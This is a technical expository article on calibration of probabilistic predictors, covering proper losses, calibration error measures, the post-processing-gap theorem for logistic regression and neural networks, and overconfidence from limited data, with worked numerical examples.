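# Calibration guarantees and uncertainty estimates when training does not meet their assumptions

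## What calibration means and what a guarantee of it assumes

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. For example, of the events it gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. The idea comes from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a 1920 table in which Hallenbeck compared 123 rain forecasts with how often rain followed. Machine learning adopted the idea because many models now output a probability with each answer, and people or other programs act on those probabilities.

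Several theorems guarantee calibration, or otherwise trustworthy uncertainty estimates, under conditions such as training that reaches an ideal minimum, unlimited data, or deployment cases that resemble those used to check the model. Real training and deployment seldom meet these conditions in full. The value of a guarantee then depends on which condition fails and what other evidence there is.

### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

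A probabilistic predictor is a function f that takes an input x (an image, a patient's record, a question) and returns a probability for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no event, one number between 0 and 1 is enough. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v it outputs, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) = v. No single forecast can meet or violate this condition. One dry day after an 80% forecast of rain cannot show that the predictor is miscalibrated, but a long run of such days can.

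Here are 100 invented forecasts of rain, grouped by the probability that the forecaster stated.

| Stated probability of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 35 | 28 | 80% |

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical one. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In this example, the two points on the left lie above the diagonal and the two on the right lie below it, so the line through them is flatter than the diagonal.

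A line flatter than the diagonal indicates overconfidence, which means that the stated probability for the predicted answer is higher than the share of such answers that are right. The forecaster predicts "dry" or "rain", whichever has the larger probability. On 60 days, the forecaster gives the predicted answer a 90% probability and is right on 48 of them (80%). On the other 40 days, the forecaster gives it a 70% probability and is right on 26 (65%). Over all 100 days, the average stated probability is 82%, but only 74% of the predictions are right. An underconfident forecaster's line is steeper than the diagonal.

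With more than two possible answers, calibration can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a model gives three illnesses 60%, 30% and 10%, and among patients with that output the true shares are 60%, 10% and 30%. The top answer is right as often as the model states, so the model meets the definition of confidence calibration. But its 10% for the third illness is far too low, which would mislead a doctor worried about that illness. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, therefore use strong calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to match. They also point out that both versions average over all inputs. If the 70% forecasts come true 90% of the time in one hospital and 50% of the time in another of equal size, the pooled record looks perfect, but neither hospital should trust it.

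### Calibration, accuracy and decisions

It rained on 53 of the 100 days, so a forecaster who said "53%" every morning would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella. If the forecaster in the table had instead rounded every forecast to 0% or 100%, the predicted answer would still have been right on 74 days, but the forecaster would have claimed 100% certainty on all 100. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic therefore describe calibration as essentially orthogonal to accuracy: a classifier can be as accurate as the problem allows and have arbitrarily bad calibration.

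Calibration still matters, because people with different costs can use the same calibrated forecast. Silva Filho and colleagues give the rule for a two-way choice: one should act when the probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the summed costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a false alarm costs six units and a miss costs one, the threshold is 6/7, or about 86%. The forecaster's 90% forecasts exceed it, but acting on all 35 of those days causes seven false alarms and costs 42 units, whereas doing nothing would have cost 28. A forecast of 80%, the true frequency, would have been below the threshold and led to the lower-cost choice. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, state the general result that treating a calibrated forecast as the true probability gives the best decisions, on average over the whole population, of any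 rule that uses only the forecast, whatever the costs.

### Proper losses, and the two parts of the expected loss

A loss is a penalty on forecasts, and training consists of adjusting a model to lower it. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true probability, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. For squared loss the proof takes two lines. Let the event have true probability q and let the forecast be p:

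expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only at p = q. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper, and most classifiers are trained on it. Absolute error is not proper. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 100% has a lower average error (0.30) than a forecast of 70% (0.42).

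Averaged over many inputs, a proper loss splits into two parts. Let C be the observed frequency among all cases that share a forecast. For squared loss,

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The first part is the calibration error, and the second is the refinement error, which is the expected loss that remains after replacing each forecast with how often the event happens when that forecast is given. In the rain table, the calibration error is 0.007 and the refinement error is 0.187, which add up to the forecaster's mean squared loss of 0.194. Always forecasting 53% has no calibration error but a loss of 0.249, so the overconfident forecaster does better on squared loss. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), Sanders published the split for squared loss in 1963 and Bröcker extended it to proper losses in general in 2009.

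Post-processing replaces a model's output probability with a function of that probability alone. Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error equals the lowest loss post-processing can reach, so the calibration error is exactly how much the best post-processing would reduce the loss.

To recalibrate a model, an engineer fits a function on held-out data, which the model did not see in training, and applies it to the model's later outputs. Temperature scaling, a common method, raises each probability to a power β, its only adjustable number, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 0.65, the forecaster's 90% becomes about 81% and the 70% about 63%, close to the observed 80% and 65%. The ranking of the answers does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

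Recalibration cannot recover information that is missing from the forecasts. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a minimal example. Half of all inputs have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, but a predictor forecasts 50% for every input. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration would not change its forecasts. Its squared loss is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from merging the two kinds of input and 0.09 from randomness in the outcomes.

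The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute distance between stated probability and observed frequency. Analysts usually sort the predictions into bins and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. For the rain table this gives 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.08. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and the constant forecaster scores a perfect zero, so Silva Filho and colleagues advise reporting it together with a proper loss. Theorists often prefer the smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly.

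### Uncertainty that one probability does not express

A calibrated predictor can assign 50% to two questions for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because the outcome is random, while uncertainty about the word is epistemic because the learner lacks knowledge that a dictionary would supply. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that textbooks are too loose when they define epistemic uncertainty, as they often do, as the part that more data removes. In Young's example, every training case comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. One observation from the second region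 reveals the bit, but no amount of data from the first does. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to the pair of terms more broadly because researchers use them for several distinct quantities. A claim that a system "knows its epistemic uncertainty" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which quantity is meant and which further data would reduce it.

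Instead of a probability, a predictor can also return a set of answers, such as three candidate diagnoses or an interval for tomorrow's temperature. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, and a typical guarantee is that coverage is at least 90%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all cases, from conditional coverage, which must hold for (almost) every input separately. A method that covers 95% of common cases but only 45% of a rarer group making up a tenth of all cases still has 90% marginal coverage. A set that lists every possible answer has full coverage but is as uninformative as the constant forecast. Proofs of marginal coverage generally assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that such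 a guarantee often applies only to the whole set and may not hold if a user reduces the set to one number.

### The textbook argument and its links

The usual argument for expecting ordinary training to produce calibrated probabilities is that minimising a proper loss yields calibration. Verma and colleagues give the mathematical core of this argument, and the version below adds a final step that applies it in practice.

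1. The loss is strictly proper, so for each input x the true probability f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) has the lowest expected loss.
2. Training may choose among all predictors, so f* is one of the candidates.
3. Training minimises the population loss, the average over the whole distribution that the data come from, and reaches the minimum. It therefore returns f*.
4. The true probability is calibrated: among inputs whose true chance is 70%, the event happens in 70%.
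5. The deployed system meets cases from the same distribution, so it is calibrated there too.

The reasoning is valid, but only the fourth step is true without conditions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) calls it a folklore belief that the conclusion still holds in realistic settings.

A designer searches only the predictors that a fixed architecture of limited size can represent, and the best predictor in that class need not be f*. It need not be calibrated either, even if the class contains a calibrated predictor. In the rain example, if the class held only the forecaster from the table and the constant forecast "53%", minimising squared loss would select the table's overconfident forecaster, with a loss of 0.194, over the calibrated constant, with a loss of 0.249.

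Training also does not reliably reach the minimum. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, changes a model's parameters in small steps computed from a few examples at a time, and at best it finds an approximate local minimum. Coming close to the minimum limits miscalibration, but only weakly. For squared loss, ECE can be as large as the square root of the amount by which the model's population loss exceeds that of f*, but no larger. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore still permits an average gap of ten percentage points. The excess is also unknown, because f* is unknown.

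An optimiser lowers the training loss, which is the average loss over the training sample. Błasiok and colleagues instead analyse the population loss, the expected loss over the whole data distribution, which they consider reasonable where data are plentiful. When data are scarce and the model is flexible, a model can have a low training loss and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose each input has two possible answers, one with a true probability of 70%, and appears once in the training sample. A model that memorises the sample reaches zero training loss by giving 100% to whichever answer it saw. On fresh outcomes for the same inputs, the memorised answer is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The model is therefore overconfident by 42 points, even though it minimised a proper loss on the training sample.

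Some training does not use a proper loss, so the argument for calibration fails at its first step. For example, a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is the same whether a model that is 70% confident reports 70% or 99%.

A predictor can lose its calibration in deployment without changing, because calibration describes a predictor together with a distribution of cases. A forecast of a 53% chance of rain every day is calibrated where it rains on 53% of days, but it is wrong by 33 points in a town where it rains on 20%. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Verma and colleagues trace much of the damage from this shift to calibration's reliance on a single distribution. Shift also affects recalibration, which can correct errors left over from training provided that the held-out cases resemble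 the later ones.

If one of these assumptions fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the model may still be calibrated. The constant forecaster, for example, is perfectly calibrated even though its loss is far above the minimum. Judging whether a particular system is calibrated then requires other evidence, and different kinds of evidence address different assumptions. Mathematical results can replace "all predictors" and "the exact minimum" with weaker conditions, or bound the gap between training loss and population loss, but someone still has to check that the weaker conditions hold. Theorems about prediction sets can avoid any assumption about training and make only one about the data. Training experiments deliberately violate a chosen condition, by changing the loss, the amount of data or the optimiser, and measure the effect on the models tested. Statistical tests compare stated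 probabilities directly with outcomes, but they don't establish whether the model is calibrated on cases unlike the test sample. Verification frameworks address the deployment assumption by having developers specify the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs a component is expected to receive, and test against it. Only records of systems in use contain actual deployment cases, and they help only if they include both the forecast and the outcome.

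## Theory: calibration without reaching the best possible loss

The textbook argument applies only if training returns the true probabilities, which real training almost never does. Błasiok and colleagues showed that a model is still calibrated under a weaker condition, which is that no simple post-processing of its outputs lowers the expected loss by much. A model can meet this condition while its loss is far above the minimum. However, even flawless training does not guarantee the condition, and their counterexample is a plain logistic regression.

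### A perfectly trained model that is miscalibrated

Logistic regression computes the logit, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). When Błasiok and colleagues wrote their paper, the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, claimed that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimises cross-entropy directly.

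The counterexample has one input, x. Half the cases are in class 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are in class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 when x is below −1 and 1 when x is above 1. Between −1 and 1 it is 0.5, because the two classes are equally common there.

By symmetry the best constant is zero, which leaves a single slope w to fit. Setting the derivative of the expected cross-entropy to zero gives

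∫ x / (1 + e^(wx)) dx = 0, with x running from −1 to 3,

and the solution is w ≈ 1.447. The fitted model's forecasts then compare with the truth as follows.

| x | Model's probability of class 1 | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

The model gives every x its own forecast, so only 50% of the cases it gives a 67% forecast belong to class 1. It is overconfident where the classes overlap and underconfident elsewhere, and its ECE is about 0.12.

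More data or longer training would not fix the miscalibration, because the model already has the lowest population loss in its class. The class also contains a perfectly calibrated model, logistic regression with a slope of zero, which forecasts 0.5 for every case. Its cross-entropy is 0.693, against 0.424 for the fitted model, so minimising the loss moves the model away from calibration.

Temperature scaling also fails here. With two classes, it only multiplies the logit by one adjustable number, β, which changes the slope, and the slope is already optimal. A more flexible function, which logistic regression cannot represent, could fully correct the model's forecasts by mapping them to the three true values. This would cut the loss by 0.078, to 0.347.

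### When no post-processing helps

Błasiok and colleagues first prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function κ, applied to its forecasts, lowers the expected loss.

This follows from the split of the loss in the previous section. The best post-processing lowers the loss by exactly the calibration error. For a strictly proper loss, that error is zero only if every forecast equals its observed frequency.

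This condition compares f only with predictors made from f's own outputs, and does not involve the true probability for each input. Błasiok and colleagues describe this as local optimality, but it differs from the usual local minimum, where small changes to the model's parameters do not lower the loss. The fitted logistic regression is at a minimum in its parameters, yet post-processing would still lower its loss by 0.078.

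For some kinds of model, the two senses coincide. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf a probability. Post-processing a tree changes only these probabilities, so the result is another tree of the same size. If training sets the probabilities to minimise a proper loss over the population, the tree is calibrated, no matter how badly its questions are chosen.

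This standard is too strict for neural networks, because κ may jump arbitrarily from one forecast to the next, and a network can't be expected to represent every such function. Networks also don't need to be perfectly calibrated. The main theorem therefore restricts κ to functions of bounded slope and requires only approximate calibration.

### Smooth calibration error and the post-processing gap

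A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. The smooth calibration error is

smCE(f) = sup E[(Y − f(X)) · η(f(X))],

where the supremum (the largest value, or the limit of ever larger ones) is over all 1-Lipschitz functions η from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. The function η gives each forecast a weight. A large weighted average means that the forecasts err in a systematic way. If η could jump freely between −1 and 1, the supremum would equal the ECE, as Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, point out. Because η has bounded slope, nearly equal forecasts get nearly equal weights, and opposite errors at nearly equal forecasts mostly cancel.

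The post-processing gap is

pGap(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²] − inf E[(Y − κ(f(X)))²],

where the infimum, the corresponding lower limit, is over functions κ from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose correction κ(v) − v is 1-Lipschitz. Such a κ has a slope between 0 and 2. It can merge forecasts or spread them apart, but it can never reverse their order.

Suppose a model always forecasts 0.8 for an event that happens 70% of the time. The average of Y − f(X) is −0.1, so the best weight is −1 and the smooth calibration error is 0.1. The squared loss is 0.22. The best post-processing changes the forecast to 0.7, which lowers the loss to 0.21, so the post-processing gap is 0.01.

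The invented rain forecasts in the previous section had an ECE of 0.08, but their smooth calibration error is only 0.034, because forecasts that were too low at one end partly offset forecasts that were too high at the other. The corrections they need are gentle enough for κ to make them all, so the post-processing gap equals the whole calibration error, 0.007.

The smooth calibration error also measures, roughly, how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof that the error is within a factor of two of the distance from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes to the nearest perfectly calibrated distribution.

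The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues connects the two quantities. For every predictor and every distribution,

smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 · smCE(f).

The left inequality guarantees that the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1 if no admissible post-processing lowers the squared loss by more than 0.01. The right inequality gives the converse, that a nearly calibrated predictor always has a small gap, so the condition is no stronger than necessary.

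Because the left inequality squares the smooth error, guaranteeing an error below one percentage point requires a gap below 0.0001. No proof could improve this bound, because the constant forecast of 0.8 meets the left inequality with equality. At the other extreme, a predictor assigns 51% to events that always happen and 49% to equally common events that never do. Its smooth error is 0.0049 and its gap is 0.0097, almost twice as large.

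The post-processing gap involves only forecasts and outcomes, so an engineer with enough held-out cases can estimate it, unlike the unknown excess loss in the previous section's square-root bound on the ECE. However, the new bound controls a less strict measure of calibration than the ECE, and the difference matters a great deal for decisions.

### The proof, step by step

The right inequality comes from expanding a square. Take any admissible κ and write η(v) = κ(v) − v for its correction. After post-processing, the expected loss is

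E[(Y − f − η(f))²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2E[(Y − f)η(f)] + E[η(f)²].

The first term on the right is the original loss, so the reduction in loss is 2E[(Y − f)η(f)] − E[η(f)²]. The first expectation is at most smCE(f) by definition, and the second is never negative, so no admissible κ can reduce the loss by more than 2 · smCE(f).

For the left inequality, the proof turns a calibration error into an improvement of the forecasts.

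1. Choose any 1-Lipschitz weight function η with values in [−1, 1], and let β = E[(Y − f)η(f)]. This number is between −1 and 1.
2. Replace each forecast v by v + βη(v). If the result falls below 0 or above 1, move it to the nearest end of the interval. Since outcomes are themselves 0 or 1, this last step never increases the squared loss, and it keeps the correction 1-Lipschitz.
3. Expand the square again. The loss falls by at least 2β² − β²E[η(f)²].
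4. Since η lies between −1 and 1, E[η(f)²] is at most 1, and the loss falls by at least β².

The gap is therefore at least β² for every η. Taking the η with the largest β gives pGap(f) ≥ smCE(f)². The argument is constructive because anyone who finds weights that reveal a calibration error can use them to lower the loss.

### Why cross-entropy needs logits

The theorem fails if cross-entropy simply replaces squared loss. Błasiok and colleagues show this with two equally common kinds of input, for which the event has true probabilities of 10% and 90%. A predictor forecasts ε for the first kind and 1 − ε for the second, with ε very small. As ε shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the cross-entropy grows without limit because one case in ten incurs a loss of ln(1/ε). Correcting the forecasts to 10% and 90% would reduce the cross-entropy by 1.06 if ε is one in a million,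 and by 2.44 if it is one in a trillion. Because this reduction has no upper limit as ε shrinks, no fixed multiple of the smooth calibration error can bound it.

The remedy is to post-process the logit, t = ln(v/(1 − v)), instead of the probability v. This is natural for a neural network because it computes the logit just before its final sigmoid, where extra layers would normally go. As a function of the logit, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^t) − yt, where y is the outcome. The slope of this function changes at a rate of at most 1/4, and this bound determines all the constants in the new theorem.

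An admissible post-processing now maps t to t + η(t), where η is 1-Lipschitz and never larger than 4 in size. The matching calibration error uses weights between −1 and 1 that change by at most 1/4 for each unit of the logit. With a subscript for the logit versions, Błasiok and colleagues prove that

2 · smCE_logit² ≤ pGap_logit ≤ 4 · smCE_logit,

and that the ordinary smCE is never larger than smCE_logit. A cross-entropy gap of 0.01 therefore guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.071.

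In the example with the extreme forecasts, the limit on η means that a correction can move each logit by at most 4, which saves only about 0.4 in cross-entropy however small ε is. The logit version of the calibration error is 0.1 in this example, so the gap is at its upper bound. For the constant forecast of 0.8 when the frequency is 0.7, the best correction moves the logit from 1.39 to 0.85 and saves 0.028, a little above the lower bound of 0.02.

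Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of the result for every proper loss that is smooth in this sense, but only for yes-or-no events. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends it to any number of possible answers, which is necessary for applying it to language models.

### Structural risk minimisation and the composition assumption

The theorem says what a small gap implies. A separate argument has to show that some way of training produces a small gap. Błasiok and colleagues give one for structural risk minimisation, which minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity:

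E[(Y − f(X))²] + λμ(f).

Here μ(f) measures the complexity of the model f, for example the depth of a neural network, and λ is the penalty per unit of complexity. The first assumption, called the composition assumption, is that if f is in the class of models, so is every admissible post-processing of f. The second is that post-processing adds at most one unit of complexity.

Let f be the model that minimises the penalised loss, and write L for its expected squared loss. Any post-processed version κ∘f is also in the class, so it cannot have a lower penalised loss:

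L(f) + λμ(f) ≤ L(κ∘f) + λμ(κ∘f) ≤ L(κ∘f) + λμ(f) + λ.

Cancelling λμ(f) leaves L(f) − L(κ∘f) ≤ λ. The gap, which is the most that post-processing can reduce the loss, is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. With λ = 0.0001, for instance, the error is at most one percentage point.

This guarantee does not limit the loss itself. For example, the class of constant forecasts satisfies the composition assumption, since post-processing a constant gives another constant, but the best constant forecast is as uninformative as the daily "53%" in the previous section.

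Logistic regression does not satisfy the composition assumption, because its logit must be a linear function of the inputs and post-processing can make it nonlinear. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does not strictly satisfy the assumption either, because it may need extra layers to apply κ. Błasiok and colleagues therefore use depth as the measure of complexity and let it vary. Their practical advice is to minimise the loss over models that can represent a rich set of post-processings.

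If the assumption holds approximately, so does the guarantee. Suppose that, for every admissible κ, the class contains a model whose loss is within δ of the loss of κ∘f. If f has the lowest loss in the class, then no κ can reduce its loss by more than δ, and the smooth error is at most √δ. The square root again weakens the guarantee, since a network that can match every post-processing to within 0.001 of squared loss might still have a smooth calibration error of three percentage points.

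The same reasoning extends to calibration within groups. In an appendix, Błasiok and colleagues let the correction depend on the input as well as the forecast. For example, if no simple correction based on the forecast and the hospital lowers the loss, the forecasts are approximately calibrated in each hospital, not just overall. The guarantees are weaker for small hospitals because they contribute little to the average loss. The model class must also be able to represent corrections that differ by hospital, which is a stronger composition assumption.

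### From the theorem to trained networks

These results are proved, but they do not imply that a deep network trained in the usual way is calibrated. Proving that would require stating precisely which architectures, training settings and "natural" data distributions the claim covers, and there is no agreed way to do this. Błasiok and colleagues say explicitly that the connection is heuristic, and they offer three informal reasons to believe that good networks are locally optimal.

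A few extra layers can carry out a simple post-processing step. If that would noticeably lower the test loss, the developers of a leading model would presumably have added the layers and trained again. This is one reason to expect such a model to be calibrated even if its loss is not the best possible. Błasiok and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that finds the best model of a given size, then the best model with enough extra size to include a post-processing step, and repeats until the extra size lowers the squared loss by less than α. The loss starts at no more than 1, so the algorithm stops within 1/α rounds. The final model's smooth error is at most √α. But each round requires the best model of its size, and no known method guarantees finding that for deep networks.

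Another reason to expect calibration relies on the implicit regularisation hypothesis, a conjecture that stochastic gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus an unstated complexity penalty. If the hypothesis is true, and if post-processing adds little to the penalty, the argument for structural risk minimisation also applies to ordinary training. Researchers have not identified the penalty, so they cannot check the second condition.

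The last reason is that gradient descent may easily change a deep network from f to κ∘f. If so, it would have made this change before training ended. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture "informal and speculative".

The first reason seems the most persuasive of the three, but it has a weakness that follows from the theorem. A smooth calibration error of three percentage points can correspond to a squared loss only 0.0009 above what post-processing could reach. A developer might not notice so small an improvement, let alone retrain a network to get it. Someone who compares models by accuracy would have no reason to look for it, because a correction that leaves every forecast on the same side of 50% does not change accuracy.

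The argument also risks circularity, because the gap is small exactly when the smooth error is small, so calling a network locally optimal comes close to calling it calibrated. The theorem explains calibration only if there is an independent reason to expect a small gap. Without one, it is better to measure the gap. Temperature scaling is an admissible post-processing for β between 0 and 2, provided the logits are not extreme (with β = 0.65, for forecasts up to about 99.999%). If it lowers the cross-entropy on fresh cases by 0.02, the gap is at least 0.02 and the network is not locally optimal to that precision. If it does not lower the cross-entropy, a more flexible correction still might, as in the logistic regression example.

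The other large idealisation is that all the results above concern the population loss rather than the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is enough data, and give as an example the training of many large language models, which see each example only once. They also use the difference between the two losses to explain why older image classifiers, which nearly memorised small datasets, were often badly calibrated, whereas many newer networks trained on far more data are well calibrated. On their account, both generations were locally optimal for the training loss, but only the newer ones were close to locally optimal for the test loss. This explanation fits the pattern, but the pattern was already known, so it is only weak evidence for the explanation. For finite samples, *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*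 (2025) proves a guarantee for training with a particular penalty.

### What a small smooth error is worth to a decision maker

The theorem guarantees a small smooth calibration error, but a predictor with a small smooth calibration error can still be useless or even harmful to the people who act on it. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two forecasts.

| Stated probability of rain | Share of days | Observed frequency of rain |
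|---|---|---|
| 50.01% | half | 0% |
| 49.99% | half | 100% |

The ECE is 50.01%, close to the maximum for forecasts near 50%. The smooth calibration error is 0.005%, because the two forecasts are so close that their weights must be almost equal and the errors cancel. By this measure, the predictor is almost the same as one that forecasts 50% every day, which would be perfectly calibrated.

Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. They would be right on half of the days if they ignored the forecasts, and on all of them if they did the opposite. The post-processing gap does not reveal this because the bounded slope that made the theorem plausible for neural networks also prevents an admissible κ from reversing the order of two forecasts. The best admissible κ moves both forecasts to 50%, which lowers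 the squared loss by only 0.0001, whereas an unrestricted κ would lower it by 0.25.

Gopalan and colleagues compare a predictor of this kind with its mirror image, which leans slightly the right way and leads to the correct decision every time. The two have nearly the same smooth calibration error, so a small error doesn't show whether a predictor is an excellent or a terrible basis for decisions.

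Both groups show that adding random noise to the forecasts partly fixes this problem. Suppose we add a random number between −1 and +1 percentage points to each rain forecast before using it. The two forecasts become almost indistinguishable, and a person who trusts them is right on 49.5% of days instead of none. Someone who used the noisy forecasts in the best possible way would be right on 50.5% of days, just one percentage point more.

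In general, Gopalan and colleagues add noise drawn evenly from between −σ and σ. For every proper loss with values between −1 and 1, they prove that no post-processing of the noisy forecasts improves on them by more than a constant times

σ + smCE/σ.

The first term is the harm from the noise, and the second is the miscalibration that remains after adding it. Setting σ to the square root of the smooth calibration error (smCE) balances the two terms and gives a bound proportional to √smCE. Gopalan and colleagues construct cases in which the loss is of this order, so only the bound's constant could be improved.

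Adding noise makes the forecasts safer to trust but does not recover the information in them. Reversing the original forecasts gave the right answer every day, while the noisy forecasts are barely better than a coin flip however they are interpreted. The guarantee covers only comparisons between the noisy forecasts and other uses of equally noisy forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it fails if either side of the comparison has no noise.

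Hartline and colleagues reach a similar bound by adding the kind of noise used to protect privacy. If a predictor's distance from calibration is ε, the noisy version has an ECE of order √ε. The same bound holds for the calibration decision loss, which is the most that someone who trusts the forecasts could gain from perfect recalibration in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They also show that no method that sees only the forecasts can do fundamentally better. Any such method has an expected ECE of at least √ε/8 + ε/2 on at least one of two sequences of forecasts and outcomes, each at distance ε from calibration. At ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 1.75 percentage points.

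For some predictors, a small smCE guarantees a small ECE without added noise. Let b(v) be the observed frequency at forecast v minus v, and suppose that b is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than the forecast does. Then b can serve as the weight function η, so smCE ≥ E[b²] ≥ ECE², and the ECE is at most √smCE. The earlier table of rain forecasts meets this condition, but the one with forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% badly violates it. The logistic regression also violates it, because the true probability jumps from 0.5 to 1 at a forecast of 0.81. Whether a deployed model meets the condition has to be checked on data, and a reliability diagram with wide bins can hide jumps that violate it.

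Unlike noise, recalibration fitted on outcomes could learn to reverse the forecasts in the umbrella example. But it would have to treat forecasts 0.02 percentage points apart as different, and a realistic predictor may output thousands of distinct values with few cases at each. Gopalan and colleagues note that neither the ECE nor the calibration decision loss can be estimated efficiently from forecasts and outcomes when every kind of post-processing is allowed.

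The best correction for one decision may also be a poor one for another. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) therefore first fixes a limited class of post-processings, then looks for a single correction that does at least as well as every member of the class for every decision. Its efficiency depends on solving a related classification problem, and its guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons with corrections outside the class. For example, a class of non-decreasing functions contains the constant forecast that would make the umbrella decision right on half of the days, but not the reversal that would make it right every day.

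## Theory: limited data, regularisation and real optimisers

The guarantees in the previous section concern the population loss. With limited data, even the exact minimum of the training loss can give a miscalibrated model. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that logistic regression is overconfident in a setting with many more training cases than parameters, where the rest of the textbook argument holds, including the assumption that the model class contains the true probabilities.

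### Overconfidence from a correct model

Each case has d independent standard normal inputs, written x. The true probability of the event is σ(w*·x), where w* is the d true weights and w*·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Logistic regression with no penalty on the size of the weights fits weights ŵ to n training cases.

Bai and colleagues let n and d grow together with d/n fixed at a small value. In this limit, events forecast at any probability p between 50% and 100% happen less often than p, by roughly C · d/n, where C depends on p and on the length of w*. By symmetry, forecasts below 50% are too low. The ECE is also proportional to d/n, whereas the general bound from the first section gives only √(d/n). If w* has length 1, their formulas give C ≈ 1.3 for p = 90%, so with 100 training cases per weight, events forecast at 90% happen about 88.7% of the time.

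The fitted weights are too long and point in a slightly wrong direction. Let θ be the angle between ŵ and w*. All cases with forecast p have the same fitted logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), but their true logits differ, because ŵ and w* combine the inputs differently. For normal inputs, the observed frequency at forecast p is

E[σ((‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + ‖w*‖ · sin θ · Z)],

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of weights and Z is a standard normal variable.

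Suppose that w* has length 1 and that ŵ is 30% longer and points 30 degrees away from it, which is roughly the mismatch that the formulas give for ten training cases per weight. A forecast of 90% corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.20. Removing the excess length reduces the logit to 1.69, or 84%. Because ŵ also points in the wrong direction, part of that logit comes from combinations of inputs unrelated to the outcome, and the average true logit is only 1.46, or 81%. The true logits vary around 1.46 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Since the sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1, the low logits reduce the average probability more than the high ones raise it, and the observed frequency is 80%.

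Sampling error causes both faults. It adds a small random amount to each of the d fitted weights. Each amount is negligible when n is large, but the sum of their squares is proportional to d/n, so they lengthen ŵ in irrelevant directions. The fitted weights also overshoot along w*, by about 1% with 100 cases per weight.

Classical statistics misses this effect because it holds d fixed while n grows. The calibration error at a given forecast is then mostly random, of order 1/√n and about as likely to be positive as negative, and a bias of order d/n is negligible. Constants aside, the bias exceeds the random part once d is larger than √n. With 10,000 training cases, that means more than 100 inputs, which is not unusual.

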